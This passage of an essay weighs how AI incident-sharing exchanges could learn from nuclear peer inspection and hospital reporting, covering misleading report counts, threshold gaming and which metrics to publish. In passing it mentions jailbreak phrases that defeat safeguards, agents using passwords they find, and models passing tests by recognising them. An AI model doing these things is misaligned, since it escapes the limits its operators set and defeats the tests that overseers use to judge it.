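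INPO's membership and the regulator behind it both face new strains. Nine companies are in a federal programme to start up new kinds of reactor, but Camacho found that only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for much larger plants. Meanwhile the NRC is cutting its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, partly because the industry's performance has improved. If peer inspection helped produce that improvement, using the improvement to justify weaker public oversight could be risky.

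AI developers have some of the same reasons to help one another, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But a utility's customers usually can't switch to another reactor after an accident, while an AI company's customers can move to a rival the same day. AI also has no equivalent of the utilities' mutual insurer, and in the United States no federal regulator can shut down a model as the NRC can shut down a reactor. An AI version of INPO could copy the inspections and grades, but a developer with a poor grade would have less to fear.

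### Why millions of hospital reports taught so little

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, and many countries now run national systems. The results have been disappointing. Falls made up about a fifth of 1.7 million reports to the national system in England and Wales, according to Macrae's *The problem with incident reporting*. Analysts would learn little from another thousand reports of ordinary falls. Many systems also give staff very little feedback, so a nurse who reports a confusing drug label may never learn whether anyone read the report.

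Macrae argues that hospitals copied airlines' reporting forms and databases but not their investigators. In an airline, a short report prompts an independent safety team to find out what happened and then work with the people who can fix it. Hospitals instead spent their effort on collecting and classifying reports. Airlines have made this mistake too. In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations and would have needed a very large staff to search them for trends.

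Later work mostly agrees. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, observe that health systems have concentrated on reporting incidents rather than responding to them. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) describes local and national systems that receive more reports than they can process and don't produce adequate recommendations. It suggests that hospitals should focus on learning locally. Sehgal calls the effect of reporting systems mixed and lists weak safety culture, poor reports and a lack of lasting change among the barriers.

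Large collections can still be useful if someone reads them with a clear question in mind. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, came from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. The group agreed that collecting more reports shouldn't be a goal in itself. Hibbert and colleagues also see a role for very large systems in bringing risks to wider attention.

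There is little evidence that hospital reporting has reduced harm, but that doesn't prove it has failed, because researchers can't easily count the injuries a warning prevented and have few hospitals without a reporting system to use as a comparison. The inspector general's survey found that most hospitals that used a Patient Safety Organization believed its feedback had helped them. Even so, after so many reports, a clear effect on harm should have been easier to find.

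Part of the difference from aviation is practical. If engineers find a faulty wire in one aircraft, airlines can inspect every aircraft of that type. Hospitals differ more in their staff, equipment and routines, so a fix that works in one may not suit another. AI has both kinds of problem. A developer that finds a fault in a model can often repair it for every customer at once. A fault in how deployers give agents access to other systems is more like a hospital's problem, because each deployer sets up that access differently.

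### When more reports mean less danger

A raw count of incidents can mislead. In a hypothetical exchange, members submit twice as many reports in the second year as in the first.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 400 | 800 |
| Agent tasks | 20 million | 80 million |
| Reports per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Estimated share of incidents reported | 40% | 80% |
| Estimated incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
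| Estimated incidents per million tasks | 50 | 12.5 |

The number of reports doubled, but agents did four times as many tasks, so reports per million tasks halved. Members also became better at noticing and reporting incidents. After allowing for that, the rate of incidents fell by three-quarters, but the total stayed at about 1,000. The rate shows whether agents have become safer to use, while the total matters more to the people they harm.

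The rate can also mislead because it falls when agents do a larger share of easy work. Assume instead that members report the same share of incidents in both years, and that email tasks produce 4 reports per million and coding tasks produce 36. In the first year agents do 10 million of each, which gives 400 reports. In the second year they do 65 million email tasks and 15 million coding tasks, which gives 800. The overall rate still falls from 20 to 10 reports per million tasks, although neither kind of task has become safer. An exchange should therefore publish separate rates for different kinds of task, and perhaps count hours of work too, since one task may take a minute and another all day.

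The number of reports often rises because a company is looking harder for problems. A reader who counted Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 might conclude that its models were getting worse, when much of the increase came from wider searches. Staff may also stop reporting a fault they see every week, which would make the exchange's figures improve even though the fault remains.

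Some failures are also much easier to report than others. A jailbreak comes with a prompt and a harmful answer, so an engineer can document it in minutes. An agent that gives slightly bad financial advice to thousands of people leaves no obvious event to report. If an exchange sets its priorities by the number of reports, it will probably study jailbreaks first.

The choice of measure also affects priorities. Turbulence caused the largest share of serious injuries, but a ranking by deaths would have put it near the bottom, because it had killed only four people in the 50 years before the aviation team studied it.

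Reporting thresholds create another problem, because companies can learn to stay just below them. If a rule requires a report whenever an agent exposes the records of 100 or more customers, an auditor could compare the number of cases just below and just above that threshold. Forty cases with 90 to 99 customers and only four with 100 to 109 would suggest that someone was adjusting the count. The auditor would need the company's own logs to make this comparison, since cases below the threshold never reach the exchange.

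A very low threshold for compulsory reports could flood the exchange with poor data. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, favour a hybrid system that initially compels reports only of narrowly defined, severe events. But companies would then have a reason to describe incidents as falling just below the threshold, so the exchange would need occasional audits of those cases.

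Performance grades can similarly become less useful when nearly everyone gets the best one. In 2025 the NRC put 90 of 95 American reactors in its highest category, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Those reactors may well deserve the grade, but it can't help an inspector choose which of them to visit next. A plant can also have the top grade despite a serious problem, as Davis-Besse did while its reactor lid was corroding.

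### What AI exchanges can show so far

No AI exchange, including the Frontier Model Forum in its account of its first year, has published enough to show that its reports led to lasting changes. As Wei and Heim point out, the investigation and analysis of AI incidents are also still immature, so even a well-run exchange might struggle with this second step of the loop.

The best-documented case of one developer learning from another happened in public, when OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic eventually changed its practice. More than two months after its first disclosure, it announced that it had suspended live internet access for internal evaluations.

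Fixes are easier to test in AI than in older industries such as aviation. An engineer can give a model the same task a thousand times before and after a fix and count the failures, while an airline can't repeat a crash to find out whether a new procedure would have prevented it. If an exchange turned each serious report into a test, every member could run it within days, and the exchange would learn how many other models had the weakness.

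However, a model may pass the test because it recognises the situation or because engineers trained it on that exact case. The exchange could vary the details and keep some versions secret, but it would still have to compare test results with logs of ordinary use, because an agent that refuses a planted password in a test might accept a real one when a customer's deadline is near.

### Lessons about models that nobody uses any more

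A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so a plant can benefit for years from one good inspection. AI developers replace their models far more often. Suppose a developer retires a model after six months, and someone discovers a serious failure at the end of the second month. If analysis and repair take three months, the repair protects users for one month. SAFE's draft gives members 90 days, or about three months, to report on repairs.

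Some lessons go out of date when a model is replaced, but others last much longer. A strange phrase that defeats one model's safeguards may not work on its successor. The advice to stop an agent from using passwords it finds applies whichever model runs the agent. OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after a warning sign raises questions about who has the authority to stop a test, and those questions still apply when the model changes.

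An exchange could therefore sort its lessons by how long they are likely to last. It should send warnings about one model's quirks within hours rather than spend months perfecting the analysis. It should take more time to study problems with access, monitoring and management. Old failures are also worth keeping as tests after the model is gone, because a weakness that engineers removed from one model can return in the next.

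Replacing models quickly also makes it harder to prove that a fix worked. Suppose a model had ten incidents in the three months before a repair and five in the three months after, with the same amount of use. Even if the repair did nothing and the average were still ten, chance alone would produce five or fewer incidents about 7% of the time. More months of data would settle whether the repair worked, but the developer may have replaced the model by then. Exchanges will have to combine small incident counts from several members or rely more on repeated tests.

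### What an exchange should publish

An exchange can show that it is useful without revealing which company had which failure. It would need several metrics, because companies can improve almost any single metric without making anyone safer.

| Measure | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a report to a fix at each affected member | Shows whether warnings lead to action | Members may rush out weak fixes |
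| Share of known failures that return in new models or at other members | Shows whether fixes last and spread | A narrow definition of "the same failure" hides repeats |
| Share of recommendations that members have adopted, with outside confirmation | Separates promises from changes | Easy recommendations raise the figure |
| Incidents per million tasks, for each kind of task | Allows for growth in use | Incidents that nobody detects are missing |
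| Estimated share of incidents that members report | Helps explain a rise or fall in reports | The estimate needs a second source, such as cloud providers' records |
| Share of contributors who learn what happened to their report | Gives people a reason to report again | A polite reply can count as feedback |

The time members take to fix a flaw is probably the most useful first measure, provided that the exchange counts unfinished repairs. If two of six members fix a flaw in 5 and 9 days and the other four still haven't fixed it after 90, the average for completed repairs is 7 days, which would make the exchange look excellent even though most members remain exposed. It would be more honest to publish that a third of members had fixed the flaw within 90 days.

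Tracking how often reported failures recur is a good way to check whether quick repairs last. An exchange might keep 200 tests based on old failures and run them on every new model. If members close reports faster each year but new models fail more of these tests, the repairs aren't lasting. An outside auditor should choose some of the tests so that members can't prepare for all of them.

Even good results on all six measures wouldn't prove that the exchange caused them, because developers might have found and fixed the same flaws without it. Researchers could adapt Hausman's comparison of reactors by testing members' and non-members' public models for the same weakness before and after the exchange warns its members. If the share of successful attacks fell from 60% to 20% among members and from 60% to 45% among non-members, the warning might account for 25 of the 40 percentage points by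 which members improved.

Companies that join an exchange may already be more careful than those that don't, so researchers should check that both groups were improving at a similar pace before the warning. They should also limit the comparison to minor flaws, or to the short period before a warning becomes public, because it would be wrong to leave other companies' users exposed to a serious danger just to measure how well the exchange works.
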